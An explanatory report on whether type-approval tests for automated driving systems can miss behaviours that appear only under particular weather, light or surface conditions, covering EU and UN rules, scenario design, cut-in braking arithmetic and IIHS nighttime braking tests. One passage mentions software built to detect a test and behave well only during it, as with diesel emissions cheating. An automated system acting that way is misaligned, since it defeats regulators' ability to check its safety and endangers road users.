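# Can type-approval tests for automated driving miss behaviours that appear only under particular conditions?

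## What is type approval, and what is a context-dependent behaviour?

Type approval is the procedure by which a public authority certifies, before sale, that a type of vehicle meets the technical rules of a market. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and many other countries use it. The authority examines samples and documents, and its certificate then covers every vehicle that the manufacturer builds to the same specification. The procedure developed around parts such as brakes and lamps, whose performance a laboratory can measure in a fixed set-up. Authorities now also apply it to automated driving systems, where they must assess how software reacts to a street. Those reactions may change with the weather, the light and the state of the road surface.

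### Who applies, who tests and who decides

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers, the manufacturer sends an application and a folder of technical information to one approval authority in one member state. If that authority refuses approval, the manufacturer may not apply for the same type in another member state. The authority has to verify compliance through tests, which are carried out by its technical services, the organisations it designates as testing laboratories or as bodies for assessments and inspections. One organisation can be both approval authority and technical service. The United Kingdom's approval authority, for example, has its own in-house technical service, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*.

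The manufacturer supplies vehicles that represent the type. Where the rules give a range of values for a test condition, the technical service may choose any value in that range. The authority and the technical service may also examine the vehicle's software and algorithms as far as they consider necessary. If a type meets every rule but still presents a serious risk to safety, the authority must refuse approval.

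Approval also depends on conformity of production, meaning arrangements to ensure that cars leaving the factory match the type. In the EU, the authority checks samples at least once every three years, unless a more specific law sets another interval. According to the VDA, the German car industry's association, the procedure consisted mainly of testing prototypes before the 2018 reform. Member states must now also spot-check vehicles already on the market.

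Type approval depends on two inferences, one from the tested samples to all cars of the type, and one from the test conditions to the conditions of use. Production checks support only the first, because a car built exactly like the tested one will also have any weakness that the test conditions did not trigger.

The United States has no approval step before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, neither approves nor certifies vehicles, but since 1968 it has periodically tested some of them for compliance. NHTSA argues in *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* that this arrangement saves the cost and time of lengthy government-mandated testing. The test procedures in the federal standards govern the agency's own compliance tests, as NHTSA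 (2020) reaffirmed, and a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it. A European manufacturer, by contrast, has to satisfy an outside body before the first sale. Neither arrangement determines whether anyone tests the vehicle under particular conditions, such as low sun on a wet road.

Two UN treaties reflect this split. The 1958 Agreement serves countries that require approval before sale, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq, and its members recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, produces technical standards that each country must still write into its own law. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a rule on automated driving systems under each treaty. The one for type-approval countries, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It counts as adopted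 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) issued its notice on 30 July. A gap in the tests matters more under mutual recognition, since a behaviour that one authority misses can enter every market that accepts its certificate.

### The automated driving system and its operating conditions

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within stated operating conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the EU's approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, gives essentially the same definition. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, recognising objects and planning manoeuvres. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead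 while a human watches the road is therefore not an ADS.

The EU rules apply to vehicles that drive in a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. A small-series scheme has limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with automated parking.

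The stated operating conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which the manufacturer defines. A driverless taxi's ODD might include city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, by day and night and in rain up to a given intensity, but exclude snow. An international standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (weather, light, particles in the air) and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned this taxonomy into machine-readable code in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. For testing, they point out that a clear ODD narrows an unlimited range of real-world situations to a set that developers and assessors can work through.

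But an ODD specifies only the conditions in which the system may drive, not what it must do in them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes this as a serious gap in safety assurance. For example, an ODD may include "rain up to 10 mm per hour", but a test also needs to specify how much distance the vehicle should keep in that rain.

### One pedestrian crossing at three levels of detail

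Testers describe traffic in scenarios, which are sequences or combinations of situations in which they assess the system. Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value from its range, and only then can testers run it in a simulator or on a test track. The table shows one pedestrian crossing at all three levels, with illustrative numbers.

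| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | approaches in city traffic | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Pedestrian | walks on to the crossing | 0.8 to 2.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Distance at which the pedestrian steps out | short | 15 to 60 m | 30 m |
| Road surface | wet | water film of 0 to 1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Sun | low, straight ahead | 0 to 20 degrees above the horizon | 8 degrees |

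In the concrete scenario, the time to collision is 2.7 seconds. For crossing paths at constant speed, the European Commission defines this as the distance to the pedestrian's line of movement (here 30 m) divided by the vehicle's speed (here 11.1 m/s).

The technical service can choose any value within a range, but it can vary only the factors that were given ranges when the scenario was converted from words. Suppose the writer of the logical scenario leaves out the height of the sun. The simulator will still supply a value, perhaps a high midday sun, and then no choice of values from the remaining ranges can produce glare.

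### Holding the traffic fixed and changing the conditions

A behaviour is context-dependent if it changes under particular conditions while the traffic situation stays the same. Let *s* be the traffic situation, which consists of the road layout, the traffic rules, and the positions and movements of all road users except the vehicle under test. Let *c* be the conditions, such as rain, light, the road surface and the state of the lane markings. The vehicle's response, *R*(*s*, *c*), is whether it brakes, when and how hard, and what path it steers. The behaviour is context-dependent if *R*(*s*, *c*₁) differs from *R*(*s*, *c*₂) by more than measurement error for some pair of conditions *c*₁ and *c*₂.

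A paired test applies this definition directly. A tester runs the crossing scenario on a dry road under an overcast sky, runs it again on a wet road in low sun, and compares the two runs.

A vehicle that slows down in rain reaches the crossing later, so a pedestrian who starts on a timer will meet it at a different distance, and the traffic situation *s* will have changed. To keep *s* fixed, the tester starts the pedestrian when the vehicle passes a mark 30 m from the crossing, and counts the lower approach speed as part of the vehicle's response. Real pedestrians also hurry when it rains, but the test pedestrian must walk at the same speed in both runs of a paired test. Otherwise the tester could not tell whether the weather or the pedestrian had changed the vehicle's behaviour.

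### Where the difference comes from

A paired test reveals a difference and is silent about its cause. There are four quite different ways in which one can arise.

The manufacturer may have intended a context-dependent behaviour. For example, a vehicle may slow down in rain because its braking distance is longer. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If a vehicle can decelerate at 7 m/s² on a dry road but only 4 m/s² on a wet one, its braking distance from 40 km/h increases from about 9 m to more than 15 m. To keep the dry-road distance, it must approach at 30 km/h. The European Commission's rules provide for such behaviour as a "control strategy", which covers responses to road surface and bad weather and may include a temporary cut in maximum speed.

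The sensors, or the software that interprets their signals, may also reach their limits. For example, low sun and its reflection off a wet road can saturate a camera image so that a pedestrian is no longer visible in it. The vehicle then brakes late or not at all because it hasn't detected the pedestrian in time, even though every component is working as designed.

A software fault may also have no effect until several conditions occur together. For example, a program that combines camera and radar data might ignore the camera when it detects glare, and ignore the radar when it detects stray reflections from standing water. Each rule is sensible on its own, but when glare and standing water occur together, the program ignores both sensors and reports an empty road. A test in low sun on a dry road and another on a wet road under cloud would not reveal the fault. Unlike a sensor limit, it can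 be fixed by correcting a few lines of code, without a better camera.

Finally, somebody may have designed the software to detect the test and behave well only while it lasts, as happened with some diesel cars in emissions tests. The behaviour then depends on whether the vehicle is being tested, which is the one condition that ordinary approval testing never varies.

### Triggering conditions, and which differences are unsafe

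ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", defines a triggering condition as, roughly, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 extends the analysis to functional insufficiencies, as Skoglund and colleagues note, which can make a system unsafe even though nothing in it has broken. The European Commission makes much the same distinction. It reserves "operational safety" for hazards without system faults, and its examples include missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. Strictly, then, glare that blinds a camera is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, while the program that ignores both sensors falls under ISO 26262. The distinction matters less to a tester, because in both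 cases the behaviour stays hidden until the right combination of conditions occurs.

A triggering condition can cause harm only if it exposes a weakness in the system and the resulting error matters in that traffic situation. For example, low sun on a wet road may blind the camera every evening for a month, but the vehicle will appear to drive normally if nobody is on the crossing. To reveal the danger, a test has to combine the low sun and wet road with a pedestrian on the crossing.

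A difference in a paired test is not always a defect, because much adaptation is necessary for safety. Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics drew up behaviour specifications, as a non-binding illustration, in which the smallest gap into which a vehicle may change lanes grows in rain, at night and in fog. A vehicle that accepts the same gap in fog as in sunshine fails by that standard because its behaviour does not depend on context. A paired test must therefore specify the correct response under each condition, since the tester otherwise cannot tell whether a difference is a defect.

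The new UN regulation requires driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, UN News (2026) reported. For the EU, the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. An ADS could have half the human risk in 99 per cent of its driving and ten times the human risk in the remaining 1 per cent, when the sun is low and the road wet. Its average risk would be about 0.6 times the human level. If an assessor reads "overall" as an average over the whole ODD, this vehicle passes, although it is much more dangerous than a human driver in those conditions. The wording allows that reading, though "comparable situations" can support a stricter one.

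### Two hard cases

The first example is a vehicle that stops because it has left its ODD. The street and the pedestrian are as before, but the rain is now heavier than the manufacturer allows for, and the ADS pulls over short of the crossing. The Commission calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The behaviour is context-dependent because the response changes with the conditions while the traffic stays the same. The definition rightly makes no exception for a vehicle outside its ODD. The origin of the behaviour is intended adaptation. Whether it is safe depends on where the vehicle comes to rest, and stopping in a fast lane or on the crossing would be a poor outcome even though the intention was sound.

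The vehicle acts on its own estimate of the conditions, which can be wrong. The European Commission's rules on automated parking allow for this. If a car appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue. To an onlooker, a vehicle that stops because it misclassifies drizzle as a cloudburst looks the same as one that stops in a real cloudburst. Only a record of the system's estimate of the weather can show whether the stop resulted from a limit of perception or from design.

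The other case is a vehicle that fails at random in all weather. Suppose it overlooks the pedestrian in one run out of ten, whether the road is wet or dry. The vehicle is dangerous, but its behaviour is not context-dependent. For systems with a random element, the definition has to compare probabilities instead of single responses. The behaviour depends on context only if the distribution of responses to *s* under *c*₁ differs from the distribution under *c*₂, and here the two are identical. A tester who makes one run in each condition may still be misled, because there is an 18 per cent chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) that exactly one of the two runs fails and the weather seems to have made the difference. Only repeated runs under each condition protect against this error. They can also reveal a vehicle whose failures are both random and context-dependent, such as one that fails once in a thousand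 runs on a dry road and once in fifty on a wet one.

Some failures merely look random. If the program in the earlier example loses the pedestrian only when glare and standing water coincide, and the test log records the rain but not the angle of the sun, the failures will seem to have no pattern.

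## What do the approval rules require the tests to cover?

A tester can trace a failure to low sun only if at least one test includes low sun and somebody records the sun's height. The approval rules determine whether either step is compulsory. The EU rules list the manoeuvres that an authority must test but let it choose most of the weather conditions. The new UN rules prescribe less about the tests and rely more on the manufacturer's evidence.

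### The minimum tests in the EU

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles divides the assessment into five parts: traffic scenarios, an examination of the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, tests, rules on the credibility of simulations, and reporting from vehicles in service. The tests fall into thirteen groups. The approval authority must conduct or witness at least those that fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and it may not rely on computer simulation alone.

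Some groups cover lane keeping, lane changes, junctions, traffic rules and roadworks, obstacles in the lane, harmless objects such as a small branch, following another vehicle, cut-ins, and obstacles that come into view when the vehicle ahead swerves. The others cover parking spaces, parking facilities, motorway entries and exits, and the switch between manual and automated driving. Some entries are quite specific. For example, the fourteen variants in the group on obstacles include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, possibly with a ball or a shopping bag nearby, and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.

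No entry specifies rain, fog, darkness, glare or a wet surface. The group on parking facilities comes closest by mentioning a general lack of visibility, but its variants create this with walls and hidden pedestrians.

The general provisions that precede the list cover weather and light by requiring tests under "different environmental conditions" within the ODD. The test site's characteristics, such as its friction value, must correspond to the ODD. The authority must also vary the test parameters, and the Commission gives speed, the type and position of the target, and lane curvature as examples. Together, the chosen cases must provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences".

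Two authorities could read that last phrase differently. Suppose the tests use the fourteen obstacle variants and five conditions: dry, wet, foggy, dark, and low sun. One authority could run fourteen tests, enough to include every variant and every condition at least once, while the other could run every variant in every condition, which takes seventy tests. Both programmes cover "all" scenarios and "all" influences, but only the larger one is certain to include the crossing pedestrian in low sun. Neither includes a pedestrian in low sun on a wet road, because each test has only one of the five conditions.

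The Commission wrote the regulation's requirements so that an assessor can derive pass and fail criteria for every safety-relevant combination of parameters within the approved operating conditions, and it names brightness as one such parameter. But an assessor can have criteria for a combination that nobody has tested.

Another general provision requires the tests to confirm that the vehicle adapts its operation to environmental conditions. An authority can hardly confirm this without running a scenario under at least two conditions and comparing the results, so the provision comes close to requiring paired tests. However, the Commission does not state this explicitly or fix the number of scenarios.

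The weather during testing also depends partly on chance. The tests of junctions, traffic rules and parking spaces take place on the road, where the authority has to accept the day's weather or wait for it to change. Tests in southern Spain in July, for example, will include plenty of glare and very little fog.

### Untested conditions and the missing number

If the tests leave out an environmental condition within the ODD, the manufacturer must show, to the authority's satisfaction, that the vehicle remains under safe control in that condition. It makes sense to put this burden on the manufacturer, which knows the system best and has far more test data. The rule works less well for conditions that nobody at the manufacturer has thought of.

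The documentation requirements encourage manufacturers, to some extent, to consider combinations of conditions. The manufacturer has to analyse situations inside the ODD in which disturbances could make the vehicle unsafe, and describe its measures against bad weather, ice, dust and water. It must also generate scenarios beyond the Commission's list. The definition of a critical scenario mentions heavy rain and low sun that glares into cameras. In its guidance on deriving scenarios, the Commission suggests combining infrastructure, objects, weather and visibility, and advises manufacturers to go beyond the values in existing databases. A pedestrian on a wet crossing in low sun is therefore the kind of scenario the Commission had in mind. But the Commission says only that the search "can benefit" from combining factors, and leaves the method to the manufacturer.

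Another document lists everything the system senses, the working range of each variable, and how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. The faulty program described earlier ignores the camera in glare and the radar over standing water. In this list, the fault would appear as two reasonable entries on different lines. An assessor would have to consider the two entries together to see that the vehicle is blind when both conditions occur.

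The authority then judges whether the manufacturer has tested enough. The Commission's regulation allows it to analyse the coverage of the different tests and set minimum thresholds "for various metrics", but does not require this. Neither the provisions on the safety concept nor those on tests name a metric or give a number. Elsewhere the standard is "reasonable coverage". The model report for technical services has a heading for coverage and thresholds, so the technical service has to address them, but it could accept 60 per cent of some measure or 99. The European Commission (2025) has issued guidance on interpreting the regulation. Such guidance may help authorities agree on a level, but a binding threshold would need an amendment.

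The template for the technical service's report to its approval authority includes the conditions of each test. The template for the summary that accompanies the certificate has headings for the selected scenarios, the reasons for selecting them and the results, but not for test conditions. If an authority follows that template, authorities in other countries can learn from the summary that the vehicle passed the pedestrian test, but not whether it was raining during the test.

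The manufacturer must show that the ADS does not increase risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This limits the averaging problem described earlier, in which a low overall risk hides a high risk in rare conditions. Good performance on motorways, for example, cannot offset poor performance at pedestrian crossings. Within the crossing scenario, however, good performance on many dry days can still offset poor performance on a few wet evenings, unless the manufacturer treats a crossing in low sun as a separate scenario.

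### What changed in March 2026

The amendment included in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026 left the thirteen groups of tests, the wording on coverage and the cut-in rule unchanged. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission widened the scope of this use, revised several definitions, replaced a diagram of turning distances and extended the safety-management duties to more of the manufacturer's partners.

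The Commission added separate requirements and tests for valet parking, and two of these tests deal with perception more directly than anything in the general list. In one, testers cover a sensor that monitors the vehicle's path and check that the vehicle reacts safely. In the other, they place objects in its path that are difficult for sensors, such as those with a reflective or very uniform surface or weak contrast with the background. Weak contrast may affect a camera in the same way as fog or dusk, so this test could reveal a weakness that would also appear in those conditions. The test covers only vehicles moving at 30 km/h or less, and the Commission has not added an equivalent for the driverless taxi in city traffic.

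### A cut-in on a slippery road

Most of the regulation leaves the weather to somebody's judgement, but manufacturers must meet one requirement "independently of environmental conditions". When another vehicle moves into the lane of an automated one, the European Commission requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above a certain threshold. The TTC counts from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane.

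The following formula reproduces the thresholds in the Commission's table:

TTC = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, and *β* is the deceleration under full braking. A vehicle braking at *β* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*β*) to lose the closing speed, and dividing this by *v* gives the first term. The system takes a time *ρ*, set at 0.1 seconds, to start braking. The brakes then take a time *τ*, set at 0.3 seconds for an ordinary car, to reach full force. They work at about half force on average during this build-up, which adds *τ*/2.

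For cars whose occupants wear seat belts, the Commission assumes a *β* of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the threshold is 1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds. A slippery road changes the time the car needs, but not the threshold. The table compares this time with the threshold, assuming the other car keeps a constant speed.

| Closing speed | Threshold in the rule (6 m/s²) | Time needed at 4 m/s² | Time needed at 3 m/s² |
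|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 0.71 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.29 s | 1.64 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 1.99 s | 2.56 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 2.33 s | 3.03 s |

On a road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car closing on another vehicle at 50 km/h needs 2.56 seconds to avoid a collision by braking. The rule requires it to avoid a collision whenever the other vehicle cuts in more than 1.41 seconds ahead, so between those two times the car cannot meet the requirement by braking. If the other vehicle cuts in at the threshold, about 19.5 m ahead, the automated car will brake as hard as the road allows and still hit it at a closing speed of roughly 35 km/h. Swerving is not a reliable alternative, because steering uses the same tyre grip as braking.

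Driving more slowly in the wet makes a collision less likely, and less severe if it happens. If the other vehicle still pulls in 19.5 m ahead, the automated car can avoid it at closing speeds up to about 36 km/h. But slowing down does not make the car compliant, because the rule's time threshold falls with the closing speed. At 36 km/h the rule requires the car to avoid any collision that is at least 1.08 seconds away, but the car needs 1.92 seconds. With a deceleration of 3 m/s², the shortfall in seconds is always one-twelfth of the closing speed in metres per second, so it disappears only when the closing speed is zero. To comply fully, the car would have to drive no faster than any vehicle that might move into its lane.

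The manufacturer could instead exclude slippery roads from the ODD. The system would then have to recognise such a road and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The Commission's open-ended list of conditions that an ADS must be able to recognise includes precipitation, light, fog and lane markings, but not road grip. Detecting rain is a poor substitute for detecting low grip, as a road may be slippery long after the rain has stopped. Under the strict reading, the car in the earlier braking example would have to stay off wet roads altogether, because it can brake at only 4 m/s² on them.

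Even under the strict reading, a manufacturer may depart from the Commission's parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service. For example, it might propose a lower deceleration for wet roads. The authority would then have to decide whether the proposal was good enough, so the rule would in effect depend on judgement again rather than on a fixed number.

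In bad weather, the rule is easier to satisfy for a bus with standing passengers than for a vehicle without them. The Commission assumes a *β* of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in front of such a bus, so that the passengers don't fall, and this raises the threshold at 50 km/h to 3.05 seconds. A wet road that allows braking at 3 m/s² therefore has enough grip for the bus.

The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, but the Commission does not specify to whom or to what. If the standard is the vehicle's own camera, a manufacturer could argue that a car hidden by glare was never visible and that the rule did not apply. If the standard is a competent human observer, the rule still applies when glare hides the car from the camera but not from such an observer. Only the second reading fits well with a requirement that is supposed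 to hold in all conditions.

The list of minimum tests requires different values of TTC, distance and closing speed, and different types of vehicle, but no second surface, so the authority could test cut-ins on dry asphalt only. The car would then avoid a collision at a TTC of 1.5 seconds and pass. Adding a slippery surface might not reveal the failure. If the authority runs a severe cut-in at 1.5 seconds on the dry track and a gentle one at 3 seconds on the slippery track, the car passes both, even though the tests include both surfaces and both degrees of severity. Only a test on the slippery surface with a TTC between 1.41 and 2.56 seconds would reveal the failure.

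Elsewhere in the same annex, by contrast, the Commission specified the gap an automated vehicle must leave when turning across or into the path of traffic that has priority, but only "in dry and proper road pavement conditions". The gap is based on an approaching driver who is assumed to take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at no more than 3 m/s². For a wet junction, the manufacturer has to choose a gap and justify it.

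### The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157

The European Commission refers manufacturers to an earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, for lane changes and for pedestrians who cross a motorway. That regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a human remains available to take over. Its tests must take place in conditions in which a driver can activate the system, and a dry, clear day meets that requirement.

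The regulation's guidance on critical traffic scenarios uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. The modelled driver takes a fixed time to notice that another car is cutting in and a further fixed time to start braking, then brakes at a fixed rate. The system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

This benchmark has an advantage over a bare threshold because an engineer can in principle adjust it to the weather. Its fixed values describe a driver on a road with good grip, and applying them to a wet road would require unrealistic performance from both human and machine. A driver in fog notices the other car later, and a driver on ice cannot brake as hard. If the model's values reflected this, the system would not have to avoid collisions that no careful driver could avoid. But a careful driver on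 ice would already have slowed down, so adjusting the braking without lowering the approach speed would allow collisions that a careful driver would have avoided.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation No. 185 has a counterpart under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted both at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. In March, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained to the forum that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a vehicle-regulation database.

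A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), GTR 26 requires this evidence to come from virtual tests, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News reported that the virtual tests must also meet credibility criteria.

The authority or its technical service can run its own tests, called confirmatory testing, to check the manufacturer's claims in the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the relevant paragraph in the draft of Regulation No. 185. Under this proposal, the choice of scenarios depends on the system's function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may be virtual, and they may lie within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

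Tests inside, at and beyond the limits of an ODD check different things. If the ODD includes rain of up to 10 mm per hour, a test at 5 mm checks whether the vehicle drives safely in ordinary rain. A test at 10 mm checks whether the vehicle still drives safely at the limit and detects how close the limit is. A test at 15 mm checks that the vehicle does not start a trip, or that it stops safely if already under way.

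Testing each boundary separately can still miss dangerous combinations of conditions. This ODD includes rain of 9 mm per hour, and it also includes a sun 5 degrees above the horizon if the manufacturer has set no limit on the sun's height. An assessor might test the heaviest permitted rain under a grey sky and the lowest sun on a dry road, and find nothing wrong. Neither test would cover the dangerous combination of rain and low sun, which is within the ODD because neither factor exceeds its own limit.

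The dependence on the safety case is a more serious weakness. If the manufacturer has overlooked a combination of conditions, the safety case will omit it, and nothing in that document will prompt the assessor to test it. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed allowing the assessor to identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests and request further evidence under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor could also decide that variations of the tested conditions were necessary. EU authorities can already request additional scenarios within the ODD. Both powers help only if the assessor has an independent idea of which conditions to look for.

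### Guidance still in draft, and a regulation not yet in force

A guidance and interpretation document is meant to explain how authorities should apply both UN texts. It sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, and covers the definition of the ODD, the structure of a safety case and confirmatory testing. The working party on automated vehicles sent it to the forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. On this timetable, Regulation No. 185 could take effect before the guidance is final.

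In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, while some assessment provisions match no requirement. It asked whether the assessment section should be kept, changed or removed (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If no provision explains how an assessor should check a manufacturer's duty, one authority may test it thoroughly while another may accept a paragraph of text. The European Commission has also drawn up a list of unfinished work on testing, which includes how to test whether a safety case is suitable. The provisions on safety cases are on the agenda for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

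On 4 December 2026, Regulation No. 185 was still in its objection period. If it passes that period, it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notice. No authority can grant an approval under it before then. It will not bind every party to the 1958 Agreement, because a country can object, or accept the regulation and declare that it will not yet apply it.

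### Fixed tests or a safety case?

The debate is about how much the rules should fix in advance, not whether to keep tests. The EU already combines a minimum list of tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. The European Commission argued that the manufacturer's documentation was needed because automated driving systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests to be sufficient on their own. UN News quoted the UN's economic commission for Europe as saying that common UN rules prevent fragmented national approaches and give manufacturers clarity.

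OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, welcomed the outcome and emphasised that the texts work both for countries with type approval and for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case suits both systems because an approval authority can examine it before sale, and a regulator such as NHTSA can ask for it afterwards. China supported the texts, but its representative said that more work was necessary and that China's national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the draft GTR.

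NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the draft GTR to inform the US government's position. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, commented on the technical merit and safety value of the draft's framework for performance and assessment. These are the right points to raise, because agreeing on a framework achieves little if two assessors can apply it to the same vehicle and reach opposite results.

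Fixed tests make results comparable, because two laboratories can run the same cut-in at the same time to collision on the same surface. The manufacturer also cannot negotiate the pass mark. But the manufacturer knows the test in advance and can tune the vehicle to it, and a single set of tests can hardly suit both a car that parks itself at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway. For context-dependent behaviour, the main drawback is that a fixed test also fixes the conditions. If every laboratory tests on dry asphalt, the results may not hold on other surfaces.

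A safety case can cover the whole ODD, including conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. In the cut-in example, an assessor could ask why the vehicle is safe at 3 m/s², and would expect an answer about speed and distance rather than a pass at 1.41 seconds. The disadvantage is that the manufacturer both designs the vehicle and writes the safety case. If it did not foresee the combination of glare and standing water, it will have left that combination out of the design, the tests and the safety case, which may still be internally consistent. Mutual recognition also lets a manufacturer choose which authority to apply to, and it may prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy.

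These considerations favour rules that fix a few combinations of adverse conditions for all manufacturers and let the authority choose others after it receives the safety case. The fixed combinations would let authorities compare vehicles, and the later choices would prevent manufacturers from preparing for every test. The tests could still miss the dangerous combination, but the result would depend less on which combinations the manufacturer thought of.

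The question may become more pressing with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group examine whether these systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan was concerned that the systems' decisions are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the causes of an accident are hard to find. With a conventional system, a manufacturer can argue step by step that the camera detects a pedestrian in a given amount of glare and that the planner then brakes. An end-to-end system may have no such intermediate steps to examine. Its safety case will have to rely more on the breadth of the tests, and the EU rules set no minimum number of tests.

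## Which failures tied to particular conditions have been observed?

The EU rules leave most of the weather conditions in an approval test to the authority's judgement. This matters because researchers and regulators have documented several systems that drive worse in some conditions than in others. The clearest evidence comes from test tracks, where researchers kept the traffic situation fixed and changed the clothing, the lighting or the rain. These experiments all tested driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible for the driving. For driverless vehicles, the evidence consists of recalls and investigations in the United States, which followed problems on the road and did not include a repeat of the same scene in better conditions.

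### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three had cameras, and two also had radar. Each approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side of the road.

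The researchers combined three levels of street lighting (0, 10 and 20 lux) with four outfits for the mannequin: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, and black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. Strips at the joints help human drivers recognise a person because they show how the limbs move. Clothing counts here as a condition, not as part of the traffic situation, because it does not affect anyone's position or movement.

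The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84 per cent of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59, but the Subaru in only 2 per cent of 53.

With its headlights on low beam, the Honda slowed down for black or white clothes when the crossing was lit, but never for the jacket or the strips, lit or unlit. On the unlit crossing it did not brake for black clothes either, so a paired test of black clothes against the jacket would have found a difference only with the street lights on.

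The Mazda's results also depended on the combination. The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the mannequin, again with the headlights on low beam. A value of 100 per cent would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Mazda CX-5 | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothes | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White clothes | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
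| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kidd and Spivey measured a figure of 62 per cent for the Mazda when the pedestrian wore the jacket under 20 lux of lighting, which is worse than the 84 per cent for plain black clothes under the same lights. A tester who varied one factor at a time, starting with black clothes on an unlit crossing, would have expected the Mazda to stop. The jacket alone raises the figure from 30 to 53 per cent and the lighting alone raises it to 84, so the two gains together would take it past 100 per cent.

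These percentages rest on few runs. Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a combination once the result seemed clear, for example after two runs in a row with almost no braking, so each car made only about two runs per combination. They did no significance tests. Even so, chance can hardly explain the Honda's record over roughly two dozen runs with reflective clothing. If the car had braked at random in one run out of five, the probability of 24 failures in a row would be about 0.5 per cent. The Subaru collided only once, with the reflective strips at 10 lux, and one failure is not enough to tell whether the strips caused it.

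The Subaru's record also shows that software and sensors on the market in 2023 could handle nearly all of these combinations. The weakness is specific to certain designs, so testing one model provides little information about how another will perform.

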